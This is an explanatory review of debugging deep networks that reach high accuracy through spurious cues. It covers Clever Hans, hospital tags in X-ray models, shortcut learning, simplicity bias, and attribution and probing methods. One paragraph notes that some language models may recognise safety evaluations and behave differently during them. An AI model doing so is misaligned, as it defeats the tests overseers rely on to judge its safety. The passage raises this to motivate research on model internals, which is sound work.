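# Debugging deep learning models through their internal representations: when high accuracy hides wrong reasons

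## What it means for a model to be right for the wrong reasons

Debugging a deep learning model means finding the causes of its errors and removing them. The model learns a task from examples by adjusting many numbers, so its mistakes can't be traced to a line of code. Some faults are especially hard to find because they cause no errors at first. The model's answers are correct but depend on something other than what its builders intended. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that drew crowds in Berlin in 1904.

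Wilhelm von Osten had apparently taught his horse Hans to add, read and work out dates, and Hans answered by tapping a hoof. Strangers got correct answers too, even when von Osten was away, and a commission of thirteen men reported in September 1904 that it had found no tricks. That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran controlled tests, which he published in German in 1907. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how he compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody present did. Shown number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the totals.

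When Hans wore large blinders, he answered correctly in 89% of 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of 35 in which he could not, which pointed to a visual signal. Pfungst then found it. Without knowing it, questioners bent forward very slightly after asking the question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by giving the signal on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

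Earlier observers had varied the questions and the questioners, and the horse had still passed, but the head movement was present every time. Pfungst kept the task the same and removed the cue he suspected the answers depended on.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. One of their classifiers recognised horse photographs largely by a source tag in the corner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a similar case in medicine, where a pneumonia detector based its predictions on markers that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted the diagnosis without any information from the lungs.

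### From an image to a prediction

An image enters a neural network as a list of numbers giving the brightness of its pixels. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols, unit *j* computes

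a_j = ρ(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j),

where the a_i are the incoming numbers, the w_ij are the weights, b_j is the constant and ρ is the fixed function. The result a_j is the unit's activation. All the activations of a layer, taken together for one input, are that layer's representation of the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, recount an early look inside an image network: the first layers detected edges, and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns.

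The final layer turns the last representation into a prediction. It computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the activations, and the label with the highest score wins. With two labels a single score is enough. Suppose that a chest X-ray model's last representation held just two numbers: *o*, between 0 and 1, for signs of disease in the lungs, and *t*, which is 1 if the image carries a certain hospital's tag and 0 if it does not. The final layer predicts "diseased" whenever its score is above zero. If the score is 0.5*o* + 4*t* − 2, every tagged image comes out as diseased and every untagged one as healthy, whatever the lungs look like. If the score is 4*o* − 2, the tag makes no difference. Both final layers read the same representation, which contains the evidence of disease and the tag alike. (A real representation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a property like the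 tag may be spread over many of them.)

Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce the average error on the training examples, using only the images and their labels. To find out whether the model works on new cases, developers hold back part of the data and measure accuracy on it after training. Barez and colleagues call this the default way of assessing deep learning systems. The split is usually random, and in cross-validation developers repeat it several times with different parts held back. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, rank such tests below those that use data from another period, region or device. A random split puts images from the same hospitals, with the same tags, in both the training and test data.

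### Cues, groups and shifts

A cue is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. A spurious cue correlates with the label in the available data but is not reliably connected to it in the task. Many researchers use "shortcut" or "confounder" to mean roughly the same thing.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, requires someone to decide first which properties are relevant. Any correlation between the label and another property is then spurious, even if it is perfect. The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds do appear on water more often, so the background is real evidence about the bird. Using it is still spurious if the task is to recognise the bird by its own features, but not if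 the task is to classify by habitat. Other correlations come from the way people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) instead defines an attribute as spurious if it correlates with the label without being causally related to it. Both definitions count hospital tags as spurious. The Darmstadt definition is more useful for debugging because it separates what an engineer can find by inspection, such as whether a model uses the background, from the decision about whether the task allows it.

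Examples that share both a label and a cue value form a group. Two labels and two cue values make four groups, such as "diseased, no hospital tag". In a minority group, which is usually small, the spurious cue points to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that it can fall far below the average. They built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images and 60.0% on the worst group. On celebrity faces, where the label was hair colour and the cue was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, since both networks had classified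 at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group.

High worst-group accuracy can also mislead, because the makeup of a group can change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one training method scored well on the worst Waterbirds group, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of species within the minority group changed.

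Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers tested a model on and the data it receives in use. Hans faced one whenever a questioner stepped back. His answers stayed accurate up to three and a half metres, and beyond four and a half metres he got none right. The extra distance made the questioner's head movement harder to see without making the arithmetic any harder.

### A worked example

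Suppose a test set has 10,000 chest X-rays, half from diseased patients and half from healthy ones. A hospital tag appears on most of the diseased patients' images and few of the healthy patients' images, so it matches the label in 95% of cases. A model that uses only the tag would be 95% accurate on this test set, but only 60% accurate at a second site, where the hospitals use their tags differently and the tag matches the label in 60% of cases.

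| Group | Images in test set | Correct | Images at second site | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tag | 4,750 | 4,750 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Diseased, no tag | 250 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Healthy, tag | 250 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Healthy, no tag | 4,750 | 4,750 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) |

The model scores 95% on the test set and 0% on the 500 images where tag and label disagree. At the second site, the same model scores 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

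Most real models fall somewhere between using only the cue and ignoring it. Let *p* be the share of images on which cue and label agree, *a* the accuracy on those images and *d* the accuracy on the rest. Then

overall accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·d.

A model that combines the tag with some evidence from the lungs might have *a* = 98% and *d* = 60%. It would score 96.1% on the test set and 82.8% at the second site. A third model uses only the lungs and gets 93% of every group right, so it scores 93% on both. A developer who ranks the models by test score would put the mixed model first and the lungs-only model last, even though the lungs-only model would do best at the second site.

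### When the fault comes to light

A late-emerging failure is a fault that standard tests miss and that appears later. In the worked example, it appears after release, when conditions change. The change can be much smaller than a move to another hospital. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) simulated a small change for models that detect manufacturing defects in product photographs. The routine that resizes the images was replaced with a better one that smooths jagged edges. One model, a simple method that compares pixels with those of sound products, had been relying partly on fine-grained noise, which the smoothing removed. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a more sophisticated system based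 on a deep network, also lost accuracy noticeably.

A model's faults can also surface in downstream systems built on top of it. Developers often feed their own data through a large general model and train a small classifier on the resulting representations. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with PubMedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their classifier reached 88.6% accuracy with both classes weighted equally. It correctly classified every scan from the older of two collections, but raised a false alarm on 40% of the COVID-negative scans from the newer, more varied one. The cause was PubMedCLIP's representation, which made two scans similar when both had writing on them. Any other classifier built on that representation could inherit the weakness.

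It is less clear how much of a model's bias would survive further training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, which can change the model's weights. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases tend to remain after fine-tuning, even when the new data do not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found inherited biases, but they could correct them with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data, often with almost no loss in performance. These results are compatible, because a developer can make that correction only after learning which bias to correct.

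Fine-tuning can also introduce a fault after a model has been checked. Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network on a collection of photographs with 20 labels. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and it became one of the network's cues for "aeroplane" during the final phase of fine-tuning, so an audit before that phase could not have found the fault. The researchers also missed it when they inspected the network by eye afterwards, and found it only through an automated analysis. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for models that continue to learn after release, because an evaluation done before the weights change applies to an earlier model.

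### What a model encodes and what it uses

Output tests can catch a spurious cue if somebody already suspects it. An engineer worried about hospital tags can sort the test images into groups and compute worst-group accuracy, or cover the tags and see whether the predictions change. Without that suspicion, the engineer wouldn't know which groups to compare. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that anyone who didn't know where the scans came from could easily have overlooked the 40% false-alarm rate. Their analysis of PubMedCLIP's representation revealed the model's reliance on writing in the scans without using that information or focusing on a particular diagnostic task.

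Debugging a model through its representations means finding out which properties it encodes and which it uses. A model encodes a property if its activations contain enough information to recover that property. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. If a probe can tell tagged X-rays from untagged ones using only a layer's activations, that layer encodes the tag.

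The claim that a model uses a property is stronger than the claim that its representations contain it. In the two-number example, a probe would find the tag equally well under both final layers, though only one of those layers lets the tag affect the diagnosis. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this a main limitation of probing, since engineers train the probe separately from the model and its success doesn't show how the model reaches its own predictions. He cites an experiment in which a property was useless for the original task, because it had the same value in every training example, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. To show that a model uses a property, an engineer has to change the property inside the model and see whether the prediction changes, much as Pfungst did when he held his head still until the fourteenth tap.

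The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when every test contains the cue the model relies on. Barez and colleagues describe language models that may have learned to recognise signs of a safety evaluation and to behave differently when those signs are present. More tests of the same sort cannot distinguish such a model from a safe one, because each test supplies the cue. To examine the internals, engineers need access to the activations and a way to alter them, which outside users of a commercial model often lack. The approach also assumes that understanding a model's internals makes the resulting system safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call largely untested.

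## Why a high test score does not show what a model relies on

A random split draws training and test data from the same distribution. Test accuracy estimates the probability that the model's answer matches the label on a new example from that distribution. Two models with the same probability get the same expected score, whatever cues they use. For example, suppose every diseased patient's image in a hospital archive carries a tag and no healthy patient's image does. A model that uses only the tag and a model that diagnoses perfectly from the lungs both score 100% on any test set from that archive. Accuracy is *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*d*, where *p* is the share of images on which cue and label agree, *a* is the accuracy on those images, and *d* is the accuracy on all other images. Here *p* is 1, so *d* doesn't affect the score. A larger test set from the same archive makes the estimate more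 precise, but both models still score 100%.

An imperfect cue can still produce a high score. If the tag matches the label on 95% of test images, a model that relies only on the tag scores 95%, the same as a model that examines the lungs and gets 95% right. With two possible labels, the models disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so they can give different answers on at most 10% of the test images. On images from another hospital, they could disagree every time.

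### Shortcut learning

In a small example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they changed the positions, its accuracy fell to random guessing, so it had been using position. People would normally sort the pictures by shape, but nothing in the training data favoured that rule over the other two.

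The researchers define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same distribution but fails on data from a different distribution. An overfitted model fits the training examples but already fails on held-out ones, so ordinary testing detects overfitting but not shortcuts.

In their account, a shortcut needs an opportunity in the data and a learning method that exploits it. Opportunities often come from real regularities, such as cows standing on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that they rarely disappear when a dataset grows. On the learning side, a classifier needs only the properties that separate the labels in its training data, and it can ignore the rest of what defines an object. Standard image networks rely heavily on texture, for example, and classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The network's design also matters.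 The star-and-moon network could use position because it was fully connected, meaning that each unit received input from the whole preceding layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have done so.

Language models can take shortcuts as well. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension partly because the word "not" helped to predict the right answer. Its score fell to chance when researchers removed such regularities from the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues recommend against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results equally well. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal research in 1903.

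### Models that differ only in their random seed

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and developers normally treat it as unimportant. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) reports a test of whether equal scores imply equal models. The test involved training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed.

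The 50 networks did about equally well on held-out ImageNet photographs, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one to another. Their results diverged on stress tests, which measure performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blur or reduced contrast. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in models that assess retinal photographs, models that classify skin conditions, and BERT.

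A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The training data and the test score then don't determine how the model will behave outside that domain. In the ImageNet experiment, that behavior depended partly on the random seed.

### Why training tends to pick the easier cue

When underspecification leaves several models tied on test score, gradient training tends to favor the ones that rely on whichever predictive cue is easier to learn. This is known as simplicity bias.

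For example, suppose each example in a dataset has two numbers, and either one determines the label. The first is −1 for one label and 1 for the other. The second is 0 for one label and, for the other, −1 or 1 equally often. Gradient training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the current error. At the start, changing the weight on the first number can improve the scores of all examples at once. Changing the weight on the second number helps on examples where that number is 1 and hurts about as much where it is −1, so the effects nearly cancel. The network therefore learns to use the first number faster.

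Once the model has learned the easy cue, little error is left to drive further learning. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, each example pushes on the model's score in proportion to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. When the easy cue raises *q* from 0.5, an even guess, to 0.99, the push shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, and the second number may never affect the output much.

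*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Each example in the data had *d* numbers, of which two were informative in the way just described and the rest were noise. After training, the weight on the simple number was roughly √*d* times the weight on the harder one, which had barely changed from its starting value.

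They also tested deep networks on stacked images. One class consisted of a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, the other of a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. To find out which half a network used, the researchers replaced one half at a time with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image. Performance fell to chance when they replaced the digits but did not change when they replaced the vehicles. All four architectures gave this result, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

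In a further experiment, the easy cue could predict the label with only 95% accuracy, while each of several complex cues could predict it perfectly. The networks still used only the easy cue and scored 94% to 95% on held-out data. After the researchers removed the easy cue, networks of the same design trained on the same number of examples reached 100%. A developer who saw only the first score would not have known that a better one was possible.

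Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so they have demonstrated simplicity bias mostly on artificial datasets like these, where they built in the features themselves. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also describes the theory as incomplete. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious cues in real data are the simple ones. A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray fits that hypothesis well. Other spurious cues may be harder to learn than the property the developers care about, and simplicity bias would then help the developers.

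In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ask when more data would move a network to a more complex cue. They treat learning as compression, where the best rule is the one that minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of the labels given the rule. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, so it is better only if it saves more than that on the labels. For example, recording the labels takes about 0.29 bits per example with a cue that is right 95% of the time, and about 0.08 bits with one that is right 99% of the time. If the more accurate rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total after about 49,000 examples. If both cues are equally accurate, the complex rule saves nothing on the labels, so the simple rule gives the shorter total however much data there is. Marty and colleagues found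 that neural networks changed cues in the order this theory predicts, again on partly synthetic data.

Simplicity bias also limits what developers can learn by comparing models trained from different random seeds. If several cues are about equally easy to learn, the models can rely on different mixtures of them, and will then diverge on stress tests. But if one cue is much easier than the rest, every model may rely on it, so the models will agree with one another and make the same mistakes. Shah and colleagues found that even ensembles, which combine the predictions of several independently trained networks, depended only on the simplest cue in the study's datasets.

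### When the score does inform

The argument holds only if the cue predicts the label as well in the test data as in the training data. When the correlation is absent from the test data, models that use different cues get different scores, as happened with the star-and-moon network. Geirhos and colleagues list three conditions for a good test of this kind: it differs clearly from the training data, it has a well-defined right answer, and most current models do poorly on it. Such tests can have shortcuts of their own. After language models began to score suspiciously well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, it turned out to contain more shortcuts than its designers had expected.

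An ordinary test set also gives some evidence of what a model relies on if the correlation is imperfect, as in the worked example, where tag and label disagree on 500 images. A developer can use such images only if they can identify them and there are enough of them. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a minority group is 60%. Measured on 250 images, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. On 10 images it is about 15 points, so the same model could easily score 40% or 80%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared methods for correcting models and found that choosing between models became unreliable because the validation data had so few minority examples.

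### Pneumonia detection across three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues were among the first to measure the gap for radiology, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

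The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The same model had an AUC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, both well below its AUC on the two combined. Combining them raised the AUC because the hospital predicted the diagnosis. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images, but only about a fifth of the images without pneumonia. Ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using their content, gave an AUC of 0.861.

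Zech and colleagues then directly varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, with half from each of the two hospitals and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
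| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on internal tests. The balanced set produced the lowest internal score and the highest score in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the intervals around the five scores overlap. The gap between internal and external scores is statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and nearly zero in the balanced set.

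Scores do not always fall when a model is tested at a new hospital. The model trained at NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, but neither scored significantly lower in Indiana. Indiana had so few cases that the study could have missed a moderate drop.

### Subgroups hidden inside one label

A model can also fail within the hospital that supplied its data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied groups of patients that the labels do not distinguish. One case was a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

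The researchers then labelled which test images showed a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure had looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, which meant those patients were already being treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives a correct diagnosis might save.

Testing at another hospital might not have exposed this fault, because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that uses such a cue may perform well at new sites and still be of little clinical use. Good external results rule out cues peculiar to the original site, but the model may still rely on cues that all the sites share.

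Poor results in a subgroup don't always come from a spurious cue either. A hip-fracture model in the same study detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. The researchers attribute the lower rates to some fractures being rare and others having signs that can be faint. On a set of limb X-rays, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, where many of the original labels were wrong.

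### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Researchers still find the same weaknesses in newer medical models. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) tested models that sort photographs of the retina into seven categories, including diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The models did well on a test set drawn from pooled collections. Even a simple classifier trained on one network's representations was 93.5% accurate. The researchers then found that all the diabetic retinopathy images came from a collection stored at a width of 1,024 pixels, while the images in the other six categories came from collections stored at 512. A rule based only on width distinguished diabetic retinopathy from the other categories in 11,221 of 11,223 images.

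That leaves two images whose width does not match the diagnosis. No analysis of scores on this pool could show whether a model had learned to recognise the disease or the source of the image, so the researchers repeated their tests on a new set of images they had built.

A model's score can fall just because the test data come from a different period. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

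*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) tested mammogram classifiers and separated the effects of several patient characteristics that tend to occur together. The classifiers were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, where breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Density affected false alarms but had no significant effect on missed cases. Comparing patients by density alone, or by race alone, would have misrepresented where these models fail.

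Such comparisons are possible only if someone has recorded the relevant property. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about their images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about technical properties of the image signal, which clinical records omit.

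The evidence for language and speech models is less direct. Biecek and Samek contrast reports of language models passing bar exams with a 2024 study in which three models invented court cases in 69% to 88% of legal queries. Those models, which included GPT-3.5, are now far out of date. Answering exam questions is also a different task from finding precedents, so the gap could reflect missing knowledge as easily as a shortcut. Their speech recognition example is closer to the medical cases. OpenAI's transcription model Whisper added invented sentences to about 1% of transcripts, and did so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder, whose speech contains long pauses.

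### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

When a model does worse on new data, the developer learns that something it depended on has changed, but not what. The hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study differed in much more than their pneumonia rates. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. The researchers say they could not fully determine what caused the differences between hospitals.

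Sometimes the original test is flawed. If images of the same patient are in both the training and the test data, a model can score well because it has in effect seen the patient before. *More slices, less truth* (2022) looked at research on classifying magnetic resonance images and found that studies that split images at random usually reported more than 95% accuracy, while those that kept patients separate reported 60% to 90%. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* (2026) describes a classifier that made no errors on its test set. Its developers had no patient identifiers, so they could not rule out such overlap, and they name hidden confounding as another possible explanation. A lower score on new patients would be consistent with either explanation.

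In the experiment with the five sets of patients, the researchers went beyond comparing sites by controlling the hospital's predictive value, and the model's performance changed with it. This is good evidence that the model used some sign of the hospital, but it does not show which one. Geirhos and colleagues mention a metal token that radiographers place on the patient so that it appears in the corner of the image. Zech and colleagues found that a network could use this token, but this was a second network that they had trained to recognise hospitals. It identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

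The result shows that the images contain the information, but not how the pneumonia model obtained it. The token was also only one of many sources. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token and retraining the model would therefore have left most of the cue in the images.

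## Methods for testing whether a model uses a suspected cue

Suppose an engineer notices that most of the diseased patients' X-rays carry a hospital tag, and wants to know whether a trained pneumonia model relies on the tag. Several methods can test this, but they support claims of different strength. Some show only that the model's activations contain information about the tag. Others show that the tag contributed to a prediction, or that changing the tag changes the prediction.

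### Attribution

Attribution methods divide the score behind one prediction among the parts of the input. The simplest is occlusion. The engineer covers one part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls:

R_i = f(x) − f(x without part i).

Leave-one-out removes one part of the input at a time and measures how the model's output changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the standard for judging faster methods. It depends only on the model's outputs, but it needs a separate run for every part, which is too slow for large models with many inputs.

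Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that needs only one run forward and one pass back. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for a label, such as "diseased", and distributes it backward through the layers until it reaches the pixels. The amount that a unit receives is its relevance. Each unit *j* passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its sum:

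R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j.

Here a_i w_ij is unit *i*'s contribution to unit *j*. If the units have no added constants, the total relevance is the same in every layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the label and negative relevance as evidence against it.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a lung patch with the value 2 and a tag with the value 1. Hidden unit A adds the two inputs and gets 3. Hidden unit B multiplies the tag by three, subtracts the lung patch and gets 1. The score for "diseased" is A + 2B, which is 5. The backward pass starts from this score and assigns A a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of 2, the amounts they contributed to it. The lung patch contributed 2 to A's value and −2 to B's, and the tag contributed 1 to A's value and 3 to B's.

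| | To the lung patch | To the tag |
|---|---|---|
| From unit A (relevance 3) | 2 | 1 |
| From unit B (relevance 2) | −4 | 6 |
| Total | −2 | 7 |

According to LRP, the tag accounts for more than the whole score, and the lung patch counts slightly against "diseased".

Unit B passed on amounts larger than its own relevance because its positive and negative inputs nearly cancelled. As their sum approaches zero, these amounts grow without limit. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small stabilising number to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, describes another version of the rule that favours positive contributions and suits the early layers of image networks. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy, so two engineers can get different results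 for the same model and image.

LRP can also disagree with occlusion. The two give identical scores in a linear network, but the example isn't linear. Setting the tag to zero would make unit B's sum negative, so the unit would output zero. The network's score would fall by 3, from 5 to 2, although LRP gave the tag a relevance of 7.

The disagreement takes another form in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because transformers multiply activations by one another. You et al. illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. One version of LRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they receive 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases. In their tests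 of BERT on film reviews, a simpler version of LRP, which sends no relevance through the attention weights, agreed better with leave-one-out.

Gradient methods use the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if an input increased slightly. In the example, it is −1 for the lung patch and 7 for the tag. The gradient measures sensitivity at one point, so an input can have a large gradient even if its value is zero and it contributes nothing. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral starting image to the real one, then multiplying by how much each input differs between the two images.

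The 2020 review compared these methods by removing the pixels each method ranked highest first and tracking the model's score. With Integrated Gradients, the score fell fastest at first and then levelled off. After 10% of the pixels were removed, a photograph of a dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost intact. The method had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern the network used. With LRP and occlusion, the evidence for the label disappeared more steadily.

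To test for the hospital tag, an engineer would compute the relevance of every pixel in many tagged images and measure what share of the total falls on the tag. A consistently large share is evidence that the tag contributed to those predictions. Bach and colleagues similarly found that blue sky received positive relevance for the label "aeroplane" in an older type of image classifier. Researchers working with that dataset had already suspected that classifiers used the sky as a cue.

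The result gives a place in the image and leaves open which property of that place matters. The sky could have counted for its colour or for its smoothness. Some cues have no particular place at all, like the fine-grained noise that misled the defect detector in the study by Kauffmann and colleagues. They inserted an extra step that converts the image into frequencies and back again, which leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to each frequency. (Two extensions of LRP, SpRAy and BiLRP, help engineers find cues that nobody suspected.)

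### Probes

A probe tests for a named property wherever it appears in the input. The engineer needs a set of images and a record of which ones carry the tag. After running the images through the model without changing its weights, the engineer records the activations of one layer and trains a linear classifier on them. This classifier predicts "tag" whenever

v · a + c > 0,

where *a* is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights *v* and the constant *c*. The output is the probe's accuracy on images it was not trained on. Engineers often repeat the procedure at several layers.

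High accuracy can come from the probe's own ability to learn. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a comparison. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, supplied one. A control task uses random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

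selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

*Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) used a control task to check a probe for parts of speech. The probe sorted words into 17 categories, such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, the researchers gave each word one of 17 arbitrary labels and trained a second probe for the same number of steps. If the first probe reached 95% accuracy, that would be weak evidence about the representation if the control probe reached 90%, but much better evidence if the control probe reached only 40%.

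Selectivity can distinguish cases where accuracy is similar. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, an early language model, and found that small differences in part-of-speech accuracy came with large differences in selectivity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested networks that track whether a count is odd or even. The real probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, about what guessing would give. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones, which is a reason to start with linear probes.

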